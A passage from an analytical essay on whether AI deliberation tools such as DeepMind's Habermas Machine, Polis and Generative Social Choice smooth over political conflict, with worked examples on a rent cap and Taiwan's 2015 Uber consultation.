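One can also argue that endorsement training favours candour, because an accurate description of a dispute is one of the few things that bitter opponents can both endorse. If people value accuracy, or are relieved to see their own side stated properly, a system that maximizes endorsement will learn to give them such descriptions. Wichers asserts in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026) that a system optimizing for consensus will systematically underweight dissent, but whether it does is an empirical question that depends on what participants like.

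DeepMind has published data that could help settle this question. Researchers could check how often candidate statements that mention a disagreement within the group won against statements that don't, separately for groups split three to two and four to one. They could also compare how often statements that mention disagreement appeared among the 16 drafts and among the four that participants saw. A large drop would mean that the simulated election was removing them before anyone could vote. The 2024 article reports neither comparison.

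In their essay, the designers concede the related danger that scaling the procedure up to large groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little substance. They found the statements informative in groups of five but do not assume the same would be true for a thousand people. The larger and more varied the group, the fewer substantive claims everyone can endorse, so the pressure towards blandness grows where an honest account of the disagreement would be most useful.

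### Can a better objective repair the fault?

Wichers, a writer on technology and society, thinks that no such adjustment can help. She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held, as Mouffe does, that reasoning cannot resolve some conflicts between values. If he is right, she argues, democracy can only manage these conflicts openly, and its merit is that it "institutionalizes losing", meaning that the side that loses a vote keeps its rights and can try again. An AI system, by contrast, must optimize for something, and whoever chooses the target favours some values over others. Wichers therefore calls the fault categorical. She notes that the designers cite Mouffe and Shapiro, but argues that they acknowledge persistent disagreement without designing for it.

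Wichers's reply to the citation is fair, since one sentence in a discussion section does not change the ballot. Her categorical claim is much harder to defend. She approves of AI that maps lines of conflict for politicians and citizens without choosing a side. But such software also optimizes for something, and she notes herself that Polis lets divisive and less supported views fade into the background. Her objection therefore applies to the tools she recommends if the fault is optimization itself. If the fault is optimizing for consensus in particular, a different objective would remove it, so the problem is not categorical.

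Wichers quotes Berlin as saying that politics has to preserve "an uneasy equilibrium" between conflicting values. Such an equilibrium consists largely of settlements, and a 5 percent cap with a review after two years would be one. Berlin gives the city a reason not to describe the cap as the final truth about housing, but no reason to refuse help in finding a figure that both sides can live with for now.

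Wichers makes a stronger argument about who chooses the system's objective. She says that unelected people decide what it rewards, and that publishing the code does not let those affected change it. Unlike councillors, who can amend the rules of their own debates, a tenant who uses the Habermas Machine cannot vote to have it reward something other than endorsement. That is a serious defect in a public institution, but a city could fix it by putting the objective under the council's control.

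Zaghouani sketches what there would then be to control. In this design, endorsement is only one of four things that determine which statement wins:

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how closely the statement matches each cluster of opinion in the group. Diversity measures this for minority clusters only, and erasure penalizes leaving out important critiques. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1.

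In an invented example about the rent cap, a bland statement scores 0.9 for endorsement, 0.5 for coverage, 0.3 for diversity and 0.6 for erasure, which is subtracted. A franker statement scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. If only endorsement counts, the bland statement wins by 0.9 to 0.7. With four equal weights, the franker one wins by 0.475 to 0.275. If the other three weights are equal, the bland statement wins only when endorsement has more than 62.5 percent of the total weight. So in principle an objective can reward a group for stating its conflicts, though Wichers says no objective can repair the failure to do so.

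Zaghouani's proposal is a blueprint, without results from real groups. Its measures rely on the similarity between text embeddings, which has a known weakness because a sentence can resemble an opinion while contradicting it. The statement on speed limits might have scored quite well for coverage because it kept one participant's worry about pollution, even though it reversed the demand behind that worry.

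A second part of the design avoids some of this difficulty by requiring every candidate statement to contain a "tension" line that names an unresolved conflict of values. A majority cannot vote the line out by preferring drafts without it, because those drafts cannot enter the contest. The majority can still prefer the mildest version, so "some of us place more emphasis on ownership" might beat "some of us think the cap is theft". The requirement also prejudges whether a conflict exists, because the model would have to find one to report even in a group that agreed. An agonist's view of politics would then have entered the software in the same way that a preference for agreement did.

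Zaghouani recognizes that the weights reflect normative assumptions, and wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on acceptable ranges in a signed "deliberation constitution" before deliberation begins. This would let the people affected argue about the objective, as Wichers wants. They would have good reason to, since landlords who expect to be outnumbered would ask for a heavy penalty on erasure, while tenants who expect to win would ask for a high weight on endorsement. Somebody would still have to decide what happens if the facilitators and representatives cannot agree.

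## Do these tools take conflict out of politics?

If participants controlled the weights, they could decide how the software picks a winner. But someone else would still have chosen the question, and each participant would still answer it alone, without a party or union involved. Each of these conditions could depoliticize an issue in its own way, and they need separate tests because some have little to do with AI.

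### Who chose the question?

In DeepMind's experiments, the designers gave a language model example questions and had it write more that might divide people in the UK. Palomo Hernández points out that the examples already framed the politics. One asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" taxes for corporations, which can imply that they have already risen a good deal. The designers then removed questions that they thought likely to provoke extremist views, discriminatory language or offensive comments. Palomo Hernández found no published definition of these terms, and infers that the designers decided case by case. He contrasts this with the democratic theorist Robert Dahl's criterion that the members of an association should have exclusive control over its agenda.

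Researchers who recruit strangers to write about politics have an obvious reason to filter the questions, but a city council has less justification for doing so. If a council dropped a question about evicting tenants in arrears because people might be rude about those tenants, it would keep a central conflict over housing out of the discussion. Mouffe would accept some limits of this kind if somebody were accountable for them, but accountability is difficult when nobody has published the reasons for the limits.

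Palomo Hernández also worries about questions that the model would never generate. A search for "potentially divisive" questions finds disputes that people already recognize, so he argues that AI can't identify an established consensus and open it to challenge. For example, if no party in a city disputes that landlords may profit from housing, the model might generate a question about whether to cap rent increases at 3 or 5 percent, but not one about whether anyone should profit from housing.

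He is right about the selection criterion but claims too much about the technology. The experiments included a question on whether to privatize the National Health Service, and the consensus against doing so is among the most settled in British politics. A designer could also ask a language model to list what every party on the council takes for granted, though the list would have gaps, as a councillor's would.

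Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not really part of the Habermas Machine, and that a group could use it on a question its members had chosen. This answers most of the objection, but the procedure still has no step for changing a question the group dislikes. A tenant can use her 200 words to say that the city should be discussing why it builds so few homes. The group statement may mention this, but the group will still be ranking answers to the original question, whereas at an ordinary meeting she could propose a different one.

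Human organizers often give participants no more control than AI tools do. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, warn that AI-mediated processes give citizens an illusion of influence if they cannot decide what to discuss. The same could happen without AI, since organizers can write a limiting question without a language model. The British think tank Demos is running a trial with Camden Council in London, described in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* (2026), which began by asking residents what would be most important to them if they, or someone close to them, came to need social care. This question invites residents to imagine themselves as patients or relatives, but it does not ask who should pay for the care or whether private companies should provide it, which are the issues on which their interests are likely to conflict.

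### Writing and voting alone

Because the Habermas Machine relies on caucus mediation, its participants never address one another. Palomo Hernández compares this to the division of labour in a factory, where people perform small repetitive tasks and the machine assembles the product. He concludes that when participants change their minds, it must be because the machine has imposed a potential agreement, based on its predictions of what they would find acceptable, and not because they exchanged arguments with peers.

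A landlord's point about repair costs can reach a tenant through a tool's group statement and persuade her because it is a good point. But she cannot ask to see the bills, and he cannot ask her what she would do if the roof leaked and the rent did not cover the repair.

An agonist would also object that the tenant never meets an adversary. She encounters the landlords' view only in a text written on behalf of both sides. She may finish the session without knowing how many people disagreed with her or how much it mattered to them.

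The designers defend this arrangement in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* by arguing that people may be franker when nobody can judge them or trace a view back to them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that town halls favour those with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and that peer pressure within ideological communities punishes unorthodox views. A tenant who suspects that the rent cap will make landlords stop repairing flats might tell a machine so, but keep quiet at a meeting full of tenants' union members. Privacy protects a dissenter whom an open contest between two camps would have silenced, and agonists who want clear camps have to account for people like her.

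The designers acknowledge that caucus mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and that people who do not trust one another may have trouble carrying out a policy together. They also cite research on a Stanford platform where an automated moderator manages live conversations, which participants rated as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures. So AI need not keep people apart, although managing a conversation is a different task from writing a group's statement.

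Several projects already combine AI or other software with conversation. In Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered the opening question, and 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough, then discussed social care over three online sessions. The organizers held part of the discussion by audio alone to see if people would find it easier to speak up. Several participants said they would have preferred to see one another, and Demos concluded that video was important for building relationships. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a European product that people use to record small-group conversations on their phones. The software analyses the conversations while everyone is still present, so they can dispute its interpretation. Ohren and colleagues combined an AI platform with facilitated discussion at workshops in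 Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin.

Keeping participants apart is a design choice. An organizer could collect opinions privately, so that people write down the awkward ones, and then bring them together to argue about the draft statement. This would take more time, and saving time is one of the Habermas Machine's main selling points.

### Where are the parties and unions?

The absence of organized groups is harder to fix. Palomo Hernández criticizes the Habermas Machine for treating deliberation as a dialogue among separate individuals and giving parties, unions and associations no role at any stage. He argues that adding more individuals would not help, because organizations are needed to connect a small group's discussion with the wider public.

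A tenants' union can discover that forty people have the same leaking roof, turn their complaints into a demand, and threaten to unseat a councillor. If the council forgets its promise, the union will still be there next year to press it. Five tenants who have endorsed a group statement have no comparable way to make the council listen.

The European Citizens' Panels, which bring together people from across the European Union to make policy recommendations, are an example of participation without such organizations. Two political theorists who observed a 2023 panel on virtual worlds thought that such processes neutralized political conflict. At the first session, a virtual reality artist appeared as an avatar and presented the metaverse as a place free of the injustices of the physical world. For the second, participants received goggles and created avatars in a virtual European Commission,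 but spent almost the whole session on an ordinary video call. The panel's final recommendations called for close cooperation with the private sector. At another panel that year, on studying and training abroad, the organizers used the image generator DALL-E to give faces to the people the policy was meant to help. Several of the faces were of women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

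These are two critics' impressions, and there was no comparison panel that included unions or consumer groups. The participants may simply have thought cooperation with industry was a good idea. The routine work behind the panels is more revealing, because human staff, with some digital help, did much of what the Habermas Machine automates, including deciding what reached the ballot. Facilitators summarized and categorized what people said, and the organizers then pooled the groups' proposals and drew up the final list for a vote.

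The same critics call the Habermas Machine "deliberation without citizens". That is an exaggeration, since citizens write the opinions and critiques and choose the winning statement, though without any conversation. The critics' broader argument is more persuasive. Citizens' assemblies already treat people as individuals with no organization behind them, and consultants sell these assemblies to governments as a product. AI lets more people take part in the same way for less money. Designers who ask how to enlarge the process or remove its biases no longer ask whether it is the right one. The critics would connect deliberation to parties, unions and social movements in what they call, following Mouffe, an agonistic public sphere. They want institutions that give a voice to groups without one and that reduce material inequality. They do not reject technology as such, and approve of tools that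 workers own.

Much of this is an objection to minipublics rather than to AI. Palomo Hernández says that many of his criticisms extend to other "orchestrated" forms of deliberation. An assembly on the rent cap with human facilitators and no AI could also take its question from the council and exclude the tenants' union, though its members would at least talk to one another. AI mostly makes consultation faster and easier. A council that can get a statement from thousands of residents in an afternoon has less need to negotiate with the union, and can say that it has already consulted the tenants. This is a guess about how councils would behave, but if it is right, AI makes an existing problem worse.

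### Agreement that takes years

The political scientists Farrell and Han (2025) argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that people mostly work out what they want as members of groups. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they define a public as the people affected by a problem who recognize it and act together to solve it. Such publics compete for power indefinitely, and the losers accept defeat because they expect to bargain again and might win next time. A minipublic that meets once and dissolves cannot give losers that expectation. Farrell puts their complaint more bluntly in a blog post, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, where he says that many AI people would prefer a democracy without the politics.

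Their main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, 46 Islamic centres and community organizations, 500 childcare centres, and rural and student groups. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim members, its Black barbershops and part of its rural base supported the ruling. ISAIAH's organizers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday, and its leaders for three hours a month. They restated their shared goals, negotiated where each group would pursue its own goals, and stayed together. In 2023, still without a common position on abortion, they helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

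Farrell and Han and the designers of the Habermas Machine draw opposite lessons from another American case, the reform of the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, then had to make room for patients and donors' families. Farrell and Han say the reform took a decade, in which people with irreconcilable ideas of fairness met repeatedly until most could accept a compromise. The designers open their essay with the same case, but say it took 20 years and call this the only serious limitation of the process. They then invite readers to imagine consulting the public more efficiently.

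The delay surely mattered to patients waiting for a kidney. But if Farrell and Han are right, the repeated meetings made a compromise acceptable, and a faster process might have produced a text that nobody felt bound by. A tool like the Habermas Machine could have sped up the drafting, but it is much less clear that it could have helped doctors and patients learn any faster what they could accept.

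Farrell and Han concede that ISAIAH is not typical of American political groups, and that civil society organizations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis gain power. Organized groups also leave people out. A subtenant without a lease may be no more welcome in a tenants' union than at a council hearing, whereas a lottery among all residents could select her. This is a weakness in the critics' alternative, because some of the people with the least voice in public life belong to no organization.

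Farrell and Han do not reject the Habermas Machine either. They think it might help different groups within an interested public find a common purpose, and its designers suggest that parties could use it to write their platforms. A tenants' union and an association of small landlords could use it to draft a joint demand for repair grants, then go back to fighting over the rent cap. Using it in place of the union's own meetings would be dangerous. Farrell and Han worry similarly about campaigns that use AI to send a tailored message to each type of voter. Such campaigns may win votes in the short term, but the voters have no ties to one another and little reason to stay together when their interests diverge.

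### The argument from scale

Defenders of AI in deliberation can reply that citizens' assemblies and union meetings both leave out nearly everybody. Enríquez and colleagues say that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and describe a choice between "meaningful deliberation for the few" and superficial participation for the many. Shift workers, working parents and people who are not native speakers do badly under either arrangement. AI could translate for them, sort thousands of comments and moderate discussions, at little extra cost for each additional person.

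The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?* (2024), answers her own question with "a qualified yes". She starts with France's Great National Debate of 2019, a low-tech exercise that President Emmanuel Macron launched in response to the Yellow Vest protests. Around 500,000 people attended local meetings and at least as many contributed online, together only about 1.5 percent of the population. People who posted on the government's website could not reply to one another. Retired people, men and Macron's sympathizers were overrepresented at the local meetings.

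Landemore considers two ways to improve mass deliberation with algorithms. One is a single online forum for hundreds of thousands of people, with software to cluster their proposals. The other is a large number of randomly selected assemblies whose members rotate. She has suggested that participation by 10 to 15 percent of the population might be enough to count as mass deliberation. In France, even 10 percent would fill 67,000 assemblies of 100 people each, far more than anyone could staff with trained facilitators.

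An agonist might take a different lesson from the French case. The lower-income people from the edges of towns who had started the protests hardly took part in the official debate, and its opponents organized a rival one with about 45,000 participants. The protesters had forced the government to consult the public, but it heard mostly from other people, on four themes President Macron had chosen. Better software might have brought in more of the protesters, but they would still have been discussing his themes.

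Splitting a large group into small tables can also scatter a minority. The designers' essay proposes dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Suppose 100 of the residents rent from the same negligent landlord, and one happens to land at each table, outnumbered nine to one. If the tables' statements leave out the complaint, it disappears before the first merger, although a tenth of the residents share it. In a tenants' association, the same 100 people would have been in one room. The essay points out that residents could inspect the statements at every level, but they could discover only that their complaint was missing, not that 99 others had made it.

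Enríquez and colleagues approve of AI that discovers agreement among positions people have written, but warn that AI that generates consensus statements risks doing the deliberating for people. They would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions. They also say the evidence shows that parts of AI-assisted deliberation work in carefully designed settings, but falls short of showing that it works reliably. Their argument for using AI to scale up deliberation therefore mainly supports translation, sorting and moderation, and gives the Habermas Machine only limited support.

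### Google's interest in deliberation

Palomo Hernández asks why Google would care about deliberative democracy, and suggests that publicizing a socially useful application of AI makes the technology seem less risky and so weakens the demand for regulation. Critics call this way of improving a company's image "citizenwashing". The concern extends beyond Google DeepMind to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which worked closely with large technology companies on a public forum about AI agents.

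Nobody has shown that Google's interests affected any group statement, and a motive is not evidence that they did. Researchers could test for such bias by having the Habermas Machine mediate between supporters and opponents of breaking up Google, then comparing its statements with those of a system built on another company's model.

Ownership is a more practical problem, because a city that relied on a company's mediator would depend on that company for every update and could lose the service altogether. Enríquez and colleagues recommend open-source platforms such as Decidim and deliberation.io, which communities can inspect and adapt. The designers say one could also build a Habermas Machine from ordinary chatbots. That would free the city from DeepMind, but the city would still depend on the chatbot's supplier unless it ran an open model on its own computers.

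### Do the outputs advise or decide?

These tools would threaten political conflict more if governments let AI-written statements settle policy, but there is little sign that they do. When Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025, only the Habermas Machine's designers had used it, in their own experiments. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* (2026) draws on 50 real uses of AI in 22 countries. The most common are analysing comments, answering questions through chatbots, and translation, according to *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) by Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that worked with the OECD on the research. In Cambridge, UK, for example, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a consultation.

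People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* (2026) reports that in Derry/Londonderry, a city with a history of violent conflict, the charity Co-operation Ireland used AI to help facilitators find common ground in a community dialogue. This project comes closer to what the Habermas Machine does. Political parties have begun to experiment with AI too. Philenews' *Ένα γυαλόχαρτο για τη δημοκρατία* (2026), a Greek-language opinion piece that criticizes the Habermas Machine for smoothing over conflict, mentions that a Japanese party, Team Mirai, has used a chatbot. Agonists have less to fear from a party's use of AI than from a government's, because a party still has to defend its programme against rivals.

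In Cambridge and Derry, the software helped people analyse comments or run a discussion, but did not make the decision. The OECD found its cases through desk research and warns against generalizing from them, so some council may have adopted an AI-written statement unnoticed.

Even an advisory text can depoliticize an issue. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every automated summary determines what an institution learns. If the summary leaves out the landlords' objection, councillors may vote on the rent cap without realizing they are choosing sides. Councillors may also ignore the advice. In a 2023 OECD survey, fewer than one person in three expected their government to adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. The OECD does not think AI can repair this weak link between participation and decisions. Parties and unions can at least put pressure on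 a government that ignores them.

WeVis, a Thai group that collects public views on constitutional reform, refuses to use AI-written summaries because it believes they favour the majority and let minority views disappear. According to People Powered, WeVis instead uses AI to help people explore the full range of what participants said.

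## Do tools that report several positions avoid the objection?

Like WeVis, a city consulting on the rent cap could look for an alternative to a single summary, such as a map of opinion, a short list of rival statements, or one statement of what the two sides still dispute. None of these would attribute the tenants' view to the landlords. But each depends on a rule for which views appear and which come first.

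### How Polis ranks statements

Polis groups people by how they vote on one another's short statements, without using a language model. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the calculation in *Polis*. The software records each vote as 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". If someone has not seen a statement, it uses the average vote on that statement, and it drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and these become the axes of a map. The software sorts the people on the map into two to five clusters, using whichever number separates them best.

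For each cluster, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a given statement:

P = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so it starts at one half when a statement has no votes, and a few early votes cannot push it to 0 or 1. To find common ground, the software multiplies the estimates for all the clusters. Small and colleagues call the product "group-aware consensus". *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), a later paper by the Polis team, uses the more common name, "group-informed consensus".

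Suppose 80 tenants form one cluster and 20 landlords form the other, and everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Tenants who agree | Landlords who agree | Share of everyone | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cap increases at 3 percent" | 76 | 3 | 79% | 0.17 |
| "The city should do more about repairs" | 48 | 12 | 60% | **0.35** |
| "The cap will force small landlords to sell" | 12 | 19 | 31% | 0.14 |

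The mild statement about repairs scores 49/82 × 13/22, or about 0.35. The landlords' grievance scores 13/82 × 20/22, or about 0.14.

The 3 percent cap would rank first by headcount. Polis ranks it well below the mild statement because the tool counts each cluster equally, whatever its size, so 20 landlords can hold back a demand that 76 tenants support. Small and colleagues say this helps protect against the tyranny of the majority. It does, but by giving the landlords something close to a veto, which the tenants also have. The landlords' own grievance ranks last, below the cap they oppose. Even if the one remaining landlord agreed with it, its score would rise only to 0.15.

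The map leaves the grievance visible. Polis also lists the statements that distinguish each cluster, based partly on how much more likely its members are to agree than other participants. Here the landlords are almost six times as likely as everyone else to agree with the grievance, so it should be near the top of their list. An official who reads that list will learn what the landlords are angry about, but sorting the statements by consensus will instead show that everybody cares about repairs.

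Agreement also affects which statements people get to vote on. Few participants vote on everything, so Polis shows statements in a partly random order, weighted by a priority score that includes the square of the overall agreement rate. Other things being equal, Polis would be about 3.6 times as likely to show someone the mild statement as the grievance. In practice the ratio usually differs, because the score also favours new statements and those that help to place people on the map, which divisive statements often do. Polis is least likely to show a statement that has few supporters, spread across both sides of the main division, such as the view that nobody should profit from housing.

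*A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, by Taiwan's Public Digital Innovation Service (PDIS), presents the pull toward wider support as an advantage because it encourages people to write comments that can lead to consensus. An agonist would see the same incentive as pressure on people to leave out whatever their opponents most dislike. Votes also don't record how much a statement matters to the voter, so a tenant who mildly favours repairs counts as much as a landlord who expects to lose a building. Small and colleagues hope to let participants mark statements as important to them, which would help.

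### The Uber consultation

The best-known use of Polis was in vTaiwan, a consultation process that Taiwanese civic technologists built with the government after the Sunflower Movement, a wave of protests against how the government made decisions. In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan asked whether UberX had to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. The instructions on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* told participants that the aim was to find different groups and their shared opinions, not to count heads, and that the organizers would ask the transport ministry to respond.

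People submitted nearly 200 comments, and moderators removed about half of them as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Polis sorted the 1,238 people who had voted often enough into supporters and opponents of Uber. Both groups agreed that Uber drivers should have liability insurance covering their passengers, that regulation should be fair, and that the government should improve taxis too.

Small and colleagues observe that some of this agreement depended on the wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but accepted that taxi services could improve. Both sides wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. Small and colleagues take this as evidence that open-ended statements capture subtleties a fixed poll would miss. Mouffe would also predict this pattern, since opponents can endorse fairness and still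 disagree about what it requires.

In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng reanalysed the consultation day by day. The software found four clusters on the first official day of voting, three on the second, and two from the third day on. The comments became plainer arguments for and against Uber slightly after the clusters had merged into two. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing participants two distinct camps hardened the division, but acknowledge that they cannot tell. The question itself invited a yes or no answer. Their graphs also leave out "disagree" votes, which may make the two sides look closer than they were.

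Mouffe wants clear alternatives, so two camps need not trouble her. She would have more reason to worry about participants who tried to change the subject. One comment said that Uber was a matchmaking platform and belonged to the IT industry, which would have made the comparison with taxis irrelevant. Polis could only put this to a vote like any other statement. Other participants complained that Uber was already breaking the law and that the government should simply enforce it. A moderator deleted several of these comments, possibly for length. A shorter version, probably written by the moderator, added that citizens did not need to give their opinions on the matter, and it received more "disagree" votes than any other comment.

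Moats and Tseng call such comments "anti-political", an idea they trace to Mouffe, because the comments use existing law to close down a disagreement. That seems partly right, but the commenters were also disputing whether the consultation should take place, and rewriting such challenges as items to vote on in that same consultation does not really answer them.

### Four years later

The consultation had some effect but did not end the conflict. According to Moats and Tseng, the ministry revised several clauses of the relevant rules. Asia Times reports that Uber still had to suspend its service in February 2017 and came back two months later by working with car rental firms. In 2019 the ministry moved to make rental firms charge by the hour or the day, saying that Uber was using them to run a taxi service, which would disrupt the market (Taipei Times, 2019).

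About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei in April, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2019), which argued that the rule's real purpose was to protect the taxi fleets. The Diplomat's *Uber's Taiwan Operations in Jeopardy as Drivers Protest Rule Changes* (2019) reports that drivers threatened to seek a referendum, while Uber still refused to register as a taxi company and insisted that it was a technology company. Uber (2019), which had a stake in the dispute, accused the ministry of ignoring 7,000 public comments. The ministry then gave Uber drivers more time to take the taxi driver's exam, and hundreds of taxi drivers protested by driving slowly around the seat of government, according to Shan's *Hundreds of taxis join protest extension for Uber drivers* (2019).

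The two sides were fighting about whether Uber was a taxi business. This disagreement was already visible on the 2015 map, where one view typical of Uber's supporters was that ride-sharing did not belong in the same category as taxis. A minister who read only the points of consensus would have learned about insurance but not about this dispute. The statements that divided the groups were a better guide to the later conflict, although Uber's subsequent arrangement with the rental firms raised issues that nobody had voted on.

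This history is some evidence against the charge that such tools suppress dissent, since neither side felt bound to keep quiet. It better supports a narrower complaint, that ranking statements by consensus draws attention away from the most important conflict.

The government was not bound either. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator and co-creator of vTaiwan, as saying that the platform had not been used for any major decision since 2018. Hsu thought legislators did not take it seriously because the government had no duty to adopt its recommendations. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* is more positive, reporting that 80 percent of more than 28 cases led to "decisive government action", though that action was not necessarily what the participants had recommended.

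The method may have outlasted the platform. In an interview on SayIt (2020), Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said that a similar process inside the civil service had handled 60 cases. The Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, says that staff from the responsible agencies had to take part in vTaiwan. Officials therefore had to listen to the public, though they were not required to do what it asked.

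vTaiwan hosted the Uber case at the request of government services, but citizens could raise issues themselves through Join, a separate government platform. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* describes a group of businesswomen who used it to challenge restrictions on menstrual cups. They gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved their proposal in March 2017.

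When results are advisory, politicians still make the decision, as agonists would want. But a minority then gains little from appearing on a map of opinions unless someone is willing to press its case.

### A slate with a guarantee

A city could instead publish several complete statements, each written for a different part of the public. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for doing this with a mathematical guarantee. Participants describe their views in their own words and rate a few example statements. A language model then writes new statements and predicts how each participant would rate them.

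With 100 people and a slate of five statements, each statement should serve 20 people. The procedure finds the statement that some group of 20 would like best, scoring each group by its least satisfied member. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search among the remaining people until it has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies what they call balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, it must be possible to match everyone to a statement, with about n/k people to each, so that no neglected coalition remains. A coalition is neglected if all of the following hold:

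- It has at least n/k members.
- Some possible statement would get a rating of at least θ from every member.
- Every member's assigned statement gets a rating below θ from that member.

The guarantee is valuable because it covers every statement that anyone could write, including ones that never came up. A city could not satisfy it by offering 20 like-minded landlords a choice of five statements written by tenants. If the landlords all agree on how to rate each statement, the slate has to include one that they like as much as any that could be written.

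If the landlords share a grievance but differ on other matters, the guarantee is weaker, because one satisfied landlord is enough to meet it. The other 19 could each have a statement they like less than the one the group would have written together.

A group of 12 has no guarantee. Suppose 12 landlords oppose any rent cap, and the first four statements are assigned to 80 of the 88 tenants. The landlords then share the last statement with the eight remaining tenants, and the procedure chooses the one that leaves the least satisfied of those 20 people as satisfied as possible. The landlords may therefore get a soft compromise, although the slate had room for five distinct views. With nine statements instead of five, the threshold would fall to just over 11, and the landlords would qualify. Whoever sets the number of statements therefore determines how large a group must be to qualify for the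 guarantee.

The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. The model was worse at identifying which people could agree on a statement, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering algorithm for that.

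They tried the procedure on abortion policy. They produced five statements from the views of 100 US residents, then recruited another 100 and matched 20 of them to each statement. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". That is a strong result on a question where a single statement would either take a side or say very little. It does not show how well the statements represented small camps, since the 16 people who gave lower ratings could include every member of a camp of 12.

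Fish and colleagues explain that the procedure matches each person to one statement because counting partial agreement with several would fill the slate with vague, inoffensive statements. Here, the designers anticipated the blandness that agonists complain about and built the definition to avoid it.

A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), allows the statements in a slate to differ in length but limits their total length. It prefers to give each opinion space in proportion to its support. It rejects a weaker guarantee because a slate could then give equal space to a view and its opposite even if very few people held one of them, which it calls potentially "highly misleading".

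That makes sense for a description of public opinion, but less sense for a political contest, in which the side that is behind still needs room to make its case. Organizers of a debate before a vote normally give both sides equal time, whatever the polls show. A city could likewise give statements equal space and print the number of supporters beside each one, so that readers don't assume they have equal support.

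### "We agree on X and disagree on Y"

The Habermas Machine's designers have suggested a third kind of output, a single statement that records both an agreement and a disagreement. A statement based on the 2015 results could have read: "We agree that Uber drivers need insurance for their passengers. We disagree about whether Uber is a taxi company." To make an AI mediator produce such statements regularly, its designers would have to change how it drafts statements, how the group votes and what the reward model learns.

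Drafting is the easiest part, because a language model will describe a dispute if asked. Current instructions may discourage this. *Habermolt*, the platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users, tells each agent to propose common ground and take a clear position that most participants can support. The prompt for a simpler baseline method forbade hedging and listing both sides. Designers could reserve a few of the 16 drafts for statements that describe a disagreement, without forcing the model to invent one when the group is united.

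The voting rule needs a larger change, because a majority that ranks whole statements can choose the one with the mildest description of its opponents. Tenants also cannot easily judge which description is most accurate, because in caucus mediation they have never read what the landlords wrote.

One solution would be to split the ballot. Everyone would vote on the sentence about what the group agrees on, and it would need support from both sides, perhaps using Polis's formula. Only the landlords would vote on the sentence that gives their position, and only the tenants on theirs. Neither side could then soften the other's demand, but either could put an insult or a falsehood into the group's statement, so somebody would have to set limits and answer for them.

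The reward model learned from ratings of personal agreement, so it would then need different training data. To predict whether landlords will accept a sentence about themselves, it should learn from their answers to a question such as "Does this put your side's case as you would put it?"

Nobody seems to have tested statements of this kind against ordinary consensus statements with real groups. The closest experiment, in *Habermolt*, compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations. Two AI judges decided, from the standpoint of each participating agent, whether a method's statement represented that agent better than the baseline's. The platform's own method won 62 percent of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93 percent from the other. A method that picked the most "disagreeable" statement won 13 and 11 percent.

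These results don't show that candour loses. When the prompt asked for a position that a substantial minority or slim majority held passionately, a single call to a language model won 42 percent of the time with one judge and 71 percent with the other. The judges differ too much for either figure to be conclusive. More importantly, all these methods aimed at one position, and a landlord who rejects a statement in favour of the cap may still accept one that says the group is split.

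*Habermolt* also found that the statements most agents recognized as their own tended to be generic, while those that specified who should do what were less representative. It measured usefulness on a scale from pure principle to draft legislation. An account of an unresolved dispute would score badly on that scale, but councillors who haven't yet chosen a policy may need such an account before they need draft legislation.

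### Team Mirai's chatbot

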